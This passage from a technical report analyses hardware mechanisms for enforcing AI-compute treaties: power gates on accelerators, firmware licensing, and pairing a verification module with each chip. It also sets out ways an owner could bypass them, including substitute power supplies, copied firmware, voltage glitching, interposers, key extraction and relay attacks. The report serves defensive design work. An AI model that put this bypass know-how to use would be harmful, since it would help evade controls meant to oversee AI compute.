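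If each accelerator had its own gate and each gate made one such mistake in ten years, the run would suffer about 2.7 false shutdowns a day and lose 8.6 percent of its time. That is more than the 5 percent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess operators would accept under regulation. To keep the loss to 1 percent, each gate would have to average 86 years between mistakes. With one gate per rack, each still making one mistake in ten years, the run would need only 139 gates and lose about 0.1 percent of its time. Gating the rack feed would therefore lose less time, but a bypass is easiest there.

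Throttling one accelerator by mistake would slow the others, but nobody would lose finished work. A module could throttle an accelerator as a warning and turn it off only if the problem persisted. The warning period would give a violator more computing time, so it would have to be short.

### What control of a regulator can do to a processor

Researchers have shown that whoever controls a chip's power path has a great deal of control over the chip. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) studied a Supermicro server whose baseboard management controller (BMC) could send commands to the processor's voltage regulator. Chen and Oswald used weaknesses in the BMC to reach the regulator through software alone.

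Lowering the voltage made the Intel processor calculate incorrectly. The researchers caused errors in 194 of 253 automated tests, and 66 of these let them recover a secret key from a protected area of the processor. They then raised the voltage to as much as 2.84 volts for about a millisecond, above the processor's specified maximum of 1.52 volts. Two such pulses destroyed it. They repeated this with one other identical processor.

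At least on this server, the regulator could also halt a processor without harming it, which is closer to what a gate would need. One configuration command stalled the processor, which recovered when the researchers returned the regulator to its normal mode, provided the voltage had not fallen too far.

These experiments used server CPUs rather than AI accelerators. Supermicro told Chen and Oswald that its next generation of boards blocks the attacks by filtering commands to the regulator and protecting the BMC with secure boot. A module that relied on such commands would need the board maker's permission or its own connection to the regulator.

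Chen and Oswald describe an earlier attack, VoltPillager, in which researchers with physical access took over an Intel processor's voltage by connecting to the control line between the processor and its regulator. An accelerator's owner could similarly take control away from a module. Chen and Oswald also note that Intel's attestation for the protected area could not verify the BMC's firmware or the small connectors that link the regulator to the management bus. If an accelerator's attestation had the same gap, its signed report would look the same after the owner removed the power gate.

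### Why a substitute supply works

A die can't distinguish an approved power supply from any other that provides the right voltage and enough current. It also can't identify the source of a simple control signal. Under the Open Compute Project's specification, an accelerator card treats any voltage above about 2.3 volts on the HOST_PWRGD line as permission to start, regardless of who applies it.

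At the rack feed, the substitute power supply is an ordinary commercial product. Vertiv makes 33-kilowatt shelves for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, and Supermicro's *33kW Power Shelf* lists the same racks among its uses, along with "other AI servers". An owner who keeps a few spare shelves may be able to bypass the gate without designing any electronics. At the board input, the owner would need to repair or replace the power connection, but the voltage would not have to be very precise because an Open Compute Project card accepts a wide range.

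A substitute is much harder to build next to the die. The regulators there have to supply a very high current and handle sudden peaks. In the specification's example, an accelerator draws twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds. A poor substitute might start the chip but crash it under a heavy workload.

But the owner may be able to avoid building new regulators by disconnecting the module from the existing ones. If inspectors had replaced those with gated versions, he could buy regulators of the original type or salvage them from broken boards.

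### Sealing the gate or metering the site

One defence is to put the gate, and everything between it and the die, inside a secure enclosure. The enclosure has to surround the whole rack if the gate is at the rack feed, but it could surround a single accelerator if the gate is at the regulators, with only the higher-voltage supply crossing the wall. The gate could then stop an accelerator reversibly after an ordinary violation, while the enclosure's destructive response could be reserved for a break-in. However, most of the security would come from the enclosure, since an owner who opened it without triggering a response could supply the power himself.

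Another defence is to leave the gate exposed and look for electricity use that doesn't match its records. If the gates' records show that 10,000 accelerators have been off for a month but the site's consumption hasn't fallen, inspectors can ask the owner to explain the discrepancy. Ansari notes that large facilities already meter their power, so inspectors could begin with existing equipment. Petrie and Aarne add that power readings are difficult to falsify without physical changes, which makes them a useful check on other measurements.

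The meter's accuracy limits how small a bypass it can detect. The GB200 rack draws 120 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the rest of the rack. A site with 100,000 accelerators would draw 167 megawatts, so a meter with an error of 1 percent could miss 1.7 megawatts, enough for 1,000 accelerators. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a language model from 2022. That averages 150 kilowatts, too little for such a meter to detect.

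Meters on individual racks would be far more sensitive, because 1 percent of a rack's 120 kilowatts is less than one accelerator's share. Power shelves can already report readings, but inspectors would need meters that the owner couldn't reprogram. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered cables and generators. A second power supply for 1,000 accelerators would be bulky and produce extra heat, though on a site of this size the heat might not be noticeable from outside.

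Even a perfect meter can only detect whether accelerators are running. An owner could replace permitted work with forbidden work that uses the same amount of power. Ansari warns that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Metering is therefore best suited to catching someone who secretly runs accelerators that should be off.

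### Measuring the cost of restoring power

The main question in the dispute over power gates is how much time and money it would take to restore power to a current accelerator board independently, and nobody seems to have published an answer. A team could measure this more cheaply than it could test a complete replacement board, because the chip would stay in place. Engineers would install a gate at each of the three places, and a separate team would try to restore power without the gate's approval and keep the accelerators running under full load for several days.

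The hours of work needed to bypass a gate on each accelerator would determine how long the gate could delay a state. Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators and 500 technicians who each work 40 hours a week. For the gate to delay the state by six months, the bypass would have to take more than five hours of work per accelerator. If one technician could bypass the gates in a whole rack at the rack feed in an hour, the same workforce could bypass the gates in all 1,389 racks in about three hours.

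## Can a module control an accelerator through its firmware and secure boot?

Many current accelerators run only firmware signed by their maker, though they accept power from any supply with the right voltage. A module could try to build on this signature check by guarding the memory chip that stores the firmware, holding the key to encrypted firmware, or issuing licences that the accelerator's firmware requires. Guarding the memory chip takes the least help from the maker and is the easiest to bypass. Licensing takes more help, but it is the only one of these designs in which a copy of the firmware isn't enough to run the accelerator without the module.

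### Guarding the flash memory

An accelerator's first start-up code usually sits in a flash chip on the board, which keeps its contents without power. Large operators already put a security chip, called an external root of trust, between a processor and its flash. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes one that Google uses with server CPUs, management controllers and potentially machine-learning accelerators. It works in four steps:

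1. When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset and runs code from its own unchangeable memory.
2. Titan tests its memory and checks the signature on its own firmware.
3. It checks the signature on the processor's firmware, and blocks the processor from reading the flash in the meantime.
4. If the firmware passes, Titan releases the reset and the processor starts.

A treaty module could add a condition to the last step, such as a current approval from the regulator. It could also stop a running accelerator. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) explains that Titan can pull a board back into reset at any time.

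Adding such a chip to a board is difficult. The connection between a processor and its flash was not designed for a device in the middle, so Google had to run it more slowly than usual. Network cards and other peripherals must start before the server looks for them, and McCune and Altherr met those deadlines only by tight margins. Connecting Titan to the reset circuits required bigger changes to the board than connecting it to the flash. OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for external roots of trust, prefers a layout with two flash chips and a switch. The security chip selects which flash chip the processor reads directly.

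In either layout, the accelerator's owner can bypass the module by copying the signed firmware onto an ordinary flash chip, connecting that instead and controlling the reset signal himself. The accelerator's signature check won't stop him, because the firmware is genuine. Google's engineers weren't sure at first that Titan would be fast and reliable enough, so they designed boards that could run without it. They later no longer needed this precaution, but kept the option so that customers could supply their own security module. A treaty board wouldn't have this option, so removing the module would take more work, but the accelerator would still accept the copied firmware.

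NVIDIA's H100 also seems to rely on its external chip less than the product brief suggests. According to a respondent in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the external root of trust, "if present", checks and loads the firmware for a security processor inside the H100. That processor then checks the same firmware again, using code in its own permanent memory. The external chip controls the flash and its updates. *PowerEdge*, a Dell support page, names a firmware file for an external root of trust on the SXM version of the H100.

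According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, on the H100's generation and its successor, Blackwell, the server's driver then tells the internal processor where in system memory to find the next piece of firmware and supplies its signature. If the signature is valid, that firmware starts, then checks and launches the accelerator's main control software. A module on the flash connection could therefore monitor only the beginning of the process. It could stop the accelerator from starting by withholding the first piece of code, but the owner could supply that piece from elsewhere.

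### Whom the existing security chips protect

Companies bought these chips to protect themselves. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes an external root of trust that defends the company's Azure cloud against malware, some supply-chain attacks and malicious insiders with access to the hardware. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* reported that Cerberus intercepts a server's accesses to its firmware flash and continuously measures them. Microsoft then uses its own attestation service to decide whether the server may join the fleet and run customers' work. Microsoft could still use a server that failed the check by changing the service's rules.

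Cerberus must withstand attackers with physical access to the machine, which makes it more relevant to a treaty than ordinary security software. But a malicious insider has to hide from his employer, while engineers working for a state that breaks a treaty would have the state's support and a laboratory, and could destroy as many boards as they needed to.

The standard that Cerberus follows, NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), also has a different aim. It covers mechanisms that protect firmware, detect unauthorized changes and recover from attacks "rapidly and securely". Recovery helps an owner by returning the machine to service, whereas a gating module would have to keep it off until the regulator was satisfied. McCune and Altherr consider it a problem that some manufacturers' schemes may prevent the physical owner from running code of his choice, but a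 treaty's drafters would want that restriction.

NVIDIA's external roots of trust can already give inspectors useful evidence. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, they report a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware that a component started with. They also count how often someone has installed a debug token, a file that typically unlocks functions the maker disables before sale. But their certificates all lead back to NVIDIA, and in March 2026 NVIDIA did not support anyone else's, so a treaty organisation could not simply issue its own.

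OpenPRoT comes closer to what a treaty needs. Its code is open to inspection, and its threat model includes physical attacks by experts with custom equipment. But it is still a draft, and it leaves each hardware company to show how well its product withstands those threats.

The closest example on an AI accelerator comes from the British company Graphcore. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, added a separate security chip to a board with two of Graphcore's accelerators, so that customers could train a model without revealing it to the cloud provider. The work is divided as follows:

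| Security chip | Accelerator |
|---|---|
| Holds the device's identity and signs attestation reports | Isolates its memory from the server in a "trusted mode" |
| Agrees encryption keys with the customers | Encrypts and decrypts data at 32 gigabytes a second |
| Starts and ends each job | Reports security errors to the security chip |

The additions took up less than 1 percent of the accelerator's silicon and slowed training by less than 5 percent, so a small external chip can manage a fast accelerator with little overhead. However, when a protected job ends, the security chip wipes the accelerator's memory and returns it to normal mode, in which the accelerator runs without keys. Graphcore could have required the security chip's keys for all work by leaving out normal mode, so that the accelerator accepted only work encrypted with them.

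Even then, an attacker could have targeted the wires between the two chips. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their prototype and say that a later generation could fix it by moving the security chip's functions onto the accelerator's die. This change would be reasonable for a cloud customer, but a treaty partner would lose the separate device it hoped to inspect.

### Firmware that only the module can unlock

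A maker could encrypt the accelerator's firmware and give the key only to the module. Each time the accelerator started, the module would check its rules before releasing the key, and the accelerator would then decrypt the firmware and run it. If the owner removed the module, the accelerator couldn't decrypt its firmware and would have nothing to run.

The main objection is Petrie and Aarne's warning that one leaked copy of shared firmware could unlock a whole fleet. To use invented figures, if 200 employees had access to the decrypted firmware and each had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it during the accelerator's useful life, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent. The modified RTX 4090 cards mentioned earlier depended on leaked firmware of this kind.

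The owner might not need an employee's help. If the module decrypts the firmware and sends it across the board, his engineers can record it, and they have to succeed only once. The same is true of the key if the module sends that instead, unless the accelerator has its own secret to protect the exchange.

Making the encrypted data different for each accelerator would reduce the damage from a leak. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the data could include tuned coefficients, which are settings an accelerator needs to work properly. If the maker measured these separately for each accelerator, a leaked set would unlock only one accelerator. But an owner who learned the tuning procedure could produce new settings for the rest.

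The accelerator could also reject any firmware that the maker had not encrypted for that particular chip. A leaked copy would then be useless on its own, because the owner couldn't put it into a form the accelerator accepts. However, the protection would come from a check inside the accelerator, and the firmware's secrecy would matter little. If the maker has to build such a check anyway, it might as well make the accelerator require a licence.

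### Firmware that demands a licence

Petrie's 2024 licensing design, described earlier, assumes that the owner has a copy of the firmware. The copy is useless without a licence because the firmware itself checks for one. In the version for an attached module, the module signs a nonce from the accelerator, so the owner can't get past the check by replaying recorded answers.

Current accelerators have processors that could run this check. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's chips each have 10 to 40 small control processors, one of which can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. They add that the security code on these processors appears to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification. According to the Linux documentation, the internal security processor also controls NVLink configuration. Licensing firmware might therefore be able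 to disconnect an unlicensed accelerator from its neighbours instead of halting it, although people outside NVIDIA can't easily tell how much work that would take.

#### Counting clock cycles

Petrie measures use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track how long the chip has been working. If the owner slows the clock from 1.7 billion to 1 billion cycles a second, Petrie's week-long example licence lasts 11.6 days, but the accelerator does about the same amount of work.

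An attacker could try to stop the counter from recording some cycles. Petrie proposes comparing several clocks and cancelling the rest of the licence if they don't match. An attacker might also try to use the accelerator without triggering the comparison between its count and its allowance, so Petrie would tie that comparison to operations that happen often and are difficult to turn off. How well this works would depend on details of the chip that makers don't publish.

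The allowance also disappears when the power goes off. To keep it, the accelerator would need rewritable memory that the owner couldn't alter. If an accelerator loses power at random, once a week on average, it gets only 63 percent of the use of a weekly licence. A hundred such licences would then last 63 weeks instead of 100, which matters if the chip has only 100 spare bits to record them. An attached module largely avoids this waste, because it can issue licences that last minutes and replace a lost one immediately.

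#### Saving licences for later

An owner planning to break a treaty could leave some licences unused and start them after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Even with only one saved licence each, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. This is more than twice the 10<sup>25</sup> limit in some of the proposed agreements.

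Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators demand a signed report from each accelerator showing that it has used its earlier ones. This limits the stockpile but can't eliminate it, because honest owners need their next licence before the current one runs out. Nonces work better, provided that the accelerator makes only one request at a time and the module answers only live requests. With ten-minute licences, the same 100,000 accelerators could perform at most 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations after the module stopped approving requests, about a fortieth of the lowest proposed limit.

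### How attackers get past firmware checks

Some supporters of firmware licensing don't expect it to stop a determined state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends it as a supplement to export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and describes it as "not intended to achieve perfect security". A treaty needs stronger security, because the owner may have hundreds of thousands of accelerators and years to prepare.

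The same attack can have very different results depending on what the module controls:

| Attack | Guarded flash | Encrypted firmware | Licensing firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the firmware in use | Starts the accelerator if the owner also controls reset | Starts any accelerator that accepts the decrypted copy | Gains nothing, because the copy demands a licence |
| Inserting a device into the wires to the module | Can supply the code in the module's place | May record the key or the decrypted code | Can only block messages or pass them on |
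| Disturbing the chip during its signature check | Usually unnecessary | Unnecessary after a leak | May let in firmware that demands no licence |

#### Disturbing the signature check

According to Petrie and Aarne, the voltage disturbances described earlier are the most common physical attack on secure boot. A single attempt is unreliable, but the attacker can restart the device and try again.

Repeating the check inside the chip can make an attack take much longer. Suppose one attempt takes a second and succeeds once in 10,000 tries (invented figures). An automatic device would get past a single check in about three hours. If the chip checked twice and the attacker had to upset each check separately, the odds would be one in 100 million, and success would take about three years. The benefit shrinks if one disturbance can upset both checks, so designers also vary their timing. In his later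 paper on off-switches, Petrie recommends this along with circuits that detect disturbances. A blog post by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, says Google's Titan has such detectors, which can freeze or reset the system in response to unusual voltage, temperature or laser light.

NVIDIA's accelerators may have similar defences, but Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that the company did not claim its confidential computing feature could resist sophisticated physical tampering. That feature protects customers' data rather than a licence check, though a licence check would rely on some of the same hardware.

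#### Devices in the wires

Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records which software the machine has loaded. A separate TPM can record only what it receives over its wires. An attacker who inserts a device called an interposer on those wires may be able to send the TPM the record of approved software while the machine runs something else. Google Cloud acknowledges that standard TPM installations can be vulnerable to such attacks, and its newer designs have moved to roots of trust inside the processor. AI racks still contain separate security chips, though. NVIDIA says that some components in its GB200 switch systems keep their attestation identity in a TPM and others in an external or internal root of trust.

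One defence is to derive the device's signing key partly from a measurement of its firmware, as Graphcore's security chip does. If someone changes the firmware, the key changes too, and a remote inspector can see that the signature is wrong, but this doesn't stop the device from running.

Interposers are less of a threat to licensing, because the accelerator verifies a signature and doesn't rely on the connection to the module being secure. An interposer can delay the module's answer or fetch an answer from somewhere else, but it can't forge one. The industry's move away from separate security chips is therefore strong evidence against using a module to guard the flash, but weaker evidence against using one to issue licences.

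#### Mistakes in the firmware

Programming mistakes may be easier to exploit than physical weaknesses, and skilled outsiders might find many of them. Working without the source code, NVIDIA's offensive security team examined management-controller firmware that is common in data-centre servers. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for nine of them. Management software has many more functions than a licence check, and so more places for mistakes, but the licence check would share a chip with plenty of other code.

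An attached module has the same problem, because an owner who could rewrite its firmware could make it approve everything. Titan defends against this by checking its own firmware with unchangeable code at each start. It also signs a statement of its firmware's security version, so Google can tell which chips still need a repair.

Outsiders have had trouble even establishing how NVIDIA's protections work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered documents and experiments, and fills some gaps with informed speculation. A state with spies inside NVIDIA would know more than a treaty partner relying on public information, which might not know which mistakes to worry about.

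### The maker's signing key

A regulator can't introduce licensing firmware without the accelerator maker's signature. Petrie and Aarne point out, as a partial exception, that one of the companies that make an accelerator's components might add a licence check to its own firmware without the main designer's help. But this would restrict the accelerator only if the owner couldn't replace that component with one that lacks the check.

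The maker can also still change the firmware after the licensing rule is in place. Rollback protection rejects old versions, but not a new one that leaves out the licence check. If the American government broke a treaty, it could order NVIDIA to sign such a version and install it on every NVIDIA accelerator in the country. China could do the same with Huawei's accelerators. Firmware licensing would therefore restrain a country that imports its accelerators much more than the country where the maker is based, because the importer would have to steal the signing key, recruit one of the maker's employees or defeat the chip itself.

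Requiring two signatures on firmware could correct this imbalance. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*, some firmware on DRIVE, the company's computer platform for vehicles, already carries signatures from both NVIDIA and the equipment manufacturer. On an accelerator covered by a treaty, the second key could belong to an international body or another government, so that NVIDIA could not remove the licence check alone.

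The maker must not be able to change the rule that requires the second signature, or an update could remove it. In practice, the code or keys that enforce the rule must be permanent by the time the chip leaves the factory. Accelerators already on sale probably can't get this protection through an update unless they have an unused provision for a second key.

An open design could make the permanent part easier for other countries to check. CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes Caliptra, a root of trust that designers can build into their chips. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03 percent of an 820-square-millimetre die. A treaty could require a block like this to verify both signatures. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had built the published design and that the rest of the chip couldn't start without it.

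### Attacking a licensed accelerator before a treaty relies on it

Trying to defeat firmware licensing could help show how far to trust it. Petrie recommends that researchers with no ties to the chip makers do this, because a maker may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security. NVIDIA or another maker would sign licensing firmware for a batch of current accelerators and raise their minimum firmware version so that they rejected anything older. The researchers would then try to run a large workload without a licence.

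A purely digital bypass would be the worst result, since the owner could copy it across his fleet. The maker might be able to fix the mistake and raise the minimum firmware version again, so the researchers should repeat the test on the corrected firmware. If they kept finding new mistakes, the parties to a treaty would have little reason to trust the next version.

If only physical attacks worked, the important measurements would be how many accelerators survived and whether the bypass lasted through a restart. A voltage disturbance that had to work at every start would require permanent equipment on each board. A state might find this affordable. If the equipment cost $1,000 per accelerator, a figure chosen only for illustration, equipping 100,000 accelerators would cost $100 million, about 2 percent of their roughly $5 billion purchase price at the B200 price reported earlier. The delay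 could matter more, because the state would have to develop the equipment, manufacture it and fit it to every board. It could develop and manufacture the equipment in secret before breaking the treaty, so only the fitting time would be certain to count as warning.

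## Can module and chip be tied together against swapping, cloning and relaying?

Licensing firmware can make an accelerator wait for a signed approval, but the signature shows only that a device with the right key produced it. The owner might have moved the module to another accelerator, left it in a different room or copied its key into a substitute. Designers try to prevent this by pairing one module with one accelerator so that neither accepts a substitute. Pairing stops most of these tricks if the accelerator enforces it, but it can't show where the module is or what its sensors are measuring.

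### A pairing protocol in both directions

Pairing starts with enrolment. Each device has a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key. In a factory or a supervised workshop, the regulator stores the module's public key in the accelerator and the accelerator's public key in the module, using memory that the owner can't rewrite. Each time the accelerator starts, the two devices go through these steps:

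1. The accelerator sends the module a nonce and a temporary public number.
2. The module replies with its own nonce, its own temporary public number, and a signature that covers all four values and both devices' identities.
3. The accelerator checks the signature against the stored key. If it is valid, the accelerator signs the same information and sends its signature back.
4. The module checks the accelerator's signature.
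5. Both devices calculate the same session key, a secret they use only until the next restart.
6. Every ten minutes, the accelerator sends a fresh nonce. If the module still approves, it returns a code calculated from the nonce and the session key. If no valid code arrives, the accelerator erases the session key and stops.

The devices can use Diffie–Hellman key exchange to agree on a session key without sending it. Suppose both use the public numbers 2 and 29 (real ones are far larger). The accelerator picks the secret number 5, divides 2<sup>5</sup> by 29 and sends the remainder, 3. The module picks 8, divides 2<sup>8</sup> by 29 and sends the remainder, 24. The accelerator then divides 24<sup>5</sup> by 29, the module divides 3<sup>8</sup> by 29, and both get the same remainder, 7, which is the session key. An eavesdropper sees only 3 and 24. The signatures are still essential, because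 without them the owner could put a device in the middle that agreed a separate key with each side.

The accelerator's nonces must also be unpredictable, or the owner could collect valid answers in advance. Ansari notes that Petrie's off-switch design would get this randomness from on-chip ring oscillators, which are loops of circuits whose timing fluctuates slightly.

### Why a check by the module isn't enough

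Suppose the accelerator has no check of its own and only the module carries out step 4. If the owner attaches a different accelerator, that accelerator can't produce the right signature, so the module can record the mismatch and warn inspectors. But the original accelerator doesn't need the module's approval to run, so the owner can install it in another server and use it there.

If the module is also an interlock, it can block data to an accelerator it doesn't recognise. This stops the substitute, but the original accelerator can still work normally elsewhere. Only the original's own checks in steps 3 and 6 can prevent that.

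Theft of the module's private key is therefore worse than theft of the accelerator's. A thief with the accelerator's key can build a decoy that the module accepts as the real accelerator, but with the module's key he can build a substitute module that the accelerator accepts, and he can then use the accelerator indefinitely.

### Three ways to identify an accelerator

#### A key in the die

The simplest way to give an accelerator an identity is for the manufacturer to burn a private key into the die. NVIDIA's attestation already relies on keys stored in the chip. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might be able to extract such keys.

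#### A pattern in the chip's memory

A memory PUF avoids storing a key permanently. When SRAM, the fast memory inside a chip, powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1. Small manufacturing differences make many cells settle at the same value nearly every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Designers can take several trial readings to find the stable cells, then use error correction to turn their values into a fixed key.

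Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, looked for such patterns in ordinary computer parts and found them in NVIDIA's GTX 295, a gaming card with two graphics processors. They could read all but 720 of the 491,520 bytes of shared memory in each processor, and repeated the experiment on 17 processors. Two readings of the same processor differed in about 5 percent of the bits, while readings of different processors differed in 40 to 60 percent, so someone comparing a sample of 1,000 bits would be very unlikely to confuse two processors.

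The pattern disappeared when the researchers installed newer NVIDIA drivers, which seemed to clear much of the memory. They also couldn't read it on a newer NVIDIA card or on ATI cards. On the AMD processor they studied most closely, the hardware or start-up code had cleared the registers and cache before they could read them. A regulator therefore can't assume a current accelerator has a readable memory PUF.

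Even a readable pattern would be a poor secret. Van Aubel and colleagues warn that an attacker with administrator access could read it and impersonate the machine, and an accelerator's owner normally has that access. They prefer a design in which the pattern never leaves the chip. Like a key in the die, that design would need the manufacturer's help, but the accelerator would hold no key while its power was off.

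#### A fingerprint of an unmodified chip

Accelerators of the same model also differ slightly in performance. A program can measure these differences on an accelerator already in use, without the manufacturer's help. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, first used this to track people's computers from a web page. Their script timed the many small execution units in a graphics processor and could distinguish some machines with identical hardware and software. In a trial with more than 2,500 devices, it increased the median time a tracker could follow a device by up to 67 percent.

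Researchers have since measured stronger signals on data-centre hardware. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) timed how long each of an L40's 142 processing units takes to fetch data from a shared cache. The times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on where the unit and the data were on the chip. The averages for two L40s differed by only 0.28 cycles, but a classifier using the detailed pattern of times told the cards apart every time. An hour at full load left the pattern unchanged. Because the experiment included only two L40s, it can't show how often two cards of that model would look alike.

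*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found similar stability on two newer chips, even when programs had filled nearly all of their memory, but those chips were different products. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic, which reveal an accelerator's model but do not identify the individual chip.

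Tee and Happel ran the most relevant test, on 24 NVIDIA H200s. Their program makes an accelerator's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race, so each seed gives a different fingerprint and the owner can't replay an old one. The program identified the right accelerator 98.8 percent of the time from one run. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5 percent.

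Those results come from picking the closest match among 24 enrolled accelerators. A module has a harder task, because it must also reject unenrolled accelerators. Even if the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2 percent, checking 100,000 accelerators once each would produce about 1,200 wrong results.

Enrolment could take a long time too. Tee and Happel used eight runs of about 2.9 seconds each as the reference for each seed. A daily check for five years would need 1,825 unused seeds, which would take about 12 hours to enrol per accelerator. Enrolling enough seeds for hourly checks would take almost 12 days.

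Tee and Happel say that researchers still have to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether an adversary could simulate an accelerator well enough to fake them. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to fake the fingerprint from one program can't be sure which program will run next.

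| Identity | Help needed from the manufacturer | Main weakness | Use in pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the die | Adds the key in the factory | An attacker may extract it | Signs the accelerator's messages |
| Memory PUF | Adds a protected way to read the pattern | Anyone who reads the pattern can copy it | Produces a key that signs messages |
| Measured fingerprint | None | Nobody knows the error rate across a large fleet | Lets a module or inspector recognise the accelerator |

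A fingerprint can be used to detect bypass because it lets others recognise the accelerator, but it does not stop the accelerator from running without its module.

### Swapping modules between accelerators

An owner could attach a genuine module to a broken accelerator and run a working accelerator elsewhere. Smugglers have allegedly done something similar with whole servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro, who allegedly put non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already shipped illegally to China.

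A replica accelerator with the right sticker can't sign a nonce with the missing accelerator's key, so the module's check would expose it. If the accelerator also accepts only its own module, the owner gains nothing by moving either one. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. Inspectors could ask for the module as well and examine the pair in their own laboratory.

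Strict pairing makes repairs more complicated. If 1 percent of the modules in a fleet of 100,000 failed each year (an invented rate), the regulator would have to authorize 1,000 new pairings a year. An owner might report a working module as broken and keep it for later use. The regulator could demand the old module back, and the accelerator could keep a permanent count of its pairings so that it rejects any module it was paired with earlier.

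The regulator also needs a stable identifier for each accelerator. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes certificates that tie servers to the organisation that manages them. The certificates are based on a permanent number in each processor because the processor's attestation keys change with security updates. The organisation can cancel a certificate without waiting for the processor's manufacturer. A treaty body could use the same approach to cancel a pairing on the day it learns of a theft.

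### Cloning a module

To clone a module, the owner extracts its private key and puts the key in a device that always approves. The accelerator can't distinguish the clone from the original because the clone's answers pass its checks.

Recent attacks on server processors show that someone with physical access can sometimes extract attestation keys. Many servers offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks on TEEs, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that both place a device between the server's memory and its socket. Sakurai explains that the processors encrypt memory predictably, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted, and that both attacks use this to extract secrets. On Intel's systems, which keep the attestation key in main memory, an attacker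 can recover the key and forge attestation reports.

Fixing this weakness requires new hardware. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. As of 2026, Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic.

The makers had mostly not promised to prevent these attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that commercial TEEs explicitly exclude active hardware tampering, including devices inserted into the memory connection, from what they protect against. Intel has since proposed certificates that let a machine's owner vouch for it, and AMD has a special key for registered cloud companies. Both help a customer who trusts the owner to keep attackers away from the hardware. Under a treaty, the owner is the suspected attacker, so his assurance is little evidence that the hardware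 is secure.

A small module might not fail in the same way, because it could keep its keys inside its own chip, with no external memory for an attacker to tap, and an enclosure could protect it further. But the attacks show that a security label on a commercial processor is not evidence that it can resist a state. If each module has a unique key, the owner must repeat the extraction for every accelerator he wants to free from verification.

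### One module answering for many accelerators

An owner could instead leave one genuine module intact and let a cluster share it, much as pay-TV viewers have shared one subscription card. The module would observe one accelerator doing permitted work and send approvals to all the others.

A slow module wouldn't prevent this. Parno reported in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008) that identification operations on TPMs, the security chips mentioned earlier, took half a second or more. At half a second per operation, a module issuing approvals that last ten minutes could still serve about 1,200 accelerators.

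Pairing solves this problem more completely than the others. If every accelerator accepts only its own module's signature, the owner needs as many genuine modules as accelerators. If accelerators instead accepted approvals from any genuine module, the regulator would have to rely on each module to limit how many approvals it issues, and on inspectors to notice accelerators without modules beside them.

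### Relaying answers from another place

Relaying is harder to stop, because the owner doesn't have to steal a key or use the wrong module. The owner moves an accelerator away from its module and connects the two over a cable or network. The module still receives the accelerator's nonces and returns correct answers, while its sensors measure a decoy that does only permitted work. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists thefts of cars with keyless entry among the practical results of relaying.

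Parno described a version of this problem and called it a cuckoo attack. A user wants to check whether a computer is safe to use, but malicious software on it sends the user's questions for the computer's TPM to a different TPM, in a machine the attacker controls. That TPM reports that everything is in order.

Parno used formal logic to locate the mistake. The user knows that the computer in front of her is physically secure and that a TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy. She then trusts the computer to report correctly which TPM it contains. If the report is false, the rules imply that the computer is both trustworthy and untrustworthy. She therefore has to identify the TPM from a source other than the computer.

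Parno's preferred solution was a dedicated connector that leads directly to the TPM. This would help an inspector identify a module, but it can't secure the connection between module and accelerator against an owner who can rewire the board. Parno assumed that the user could vouch for the computer's physical integrity, which a treaty partner can't do. Cutting off the network isn't enough either, since an attacker who has extracted a TPM's key can imitate the TPM locally.

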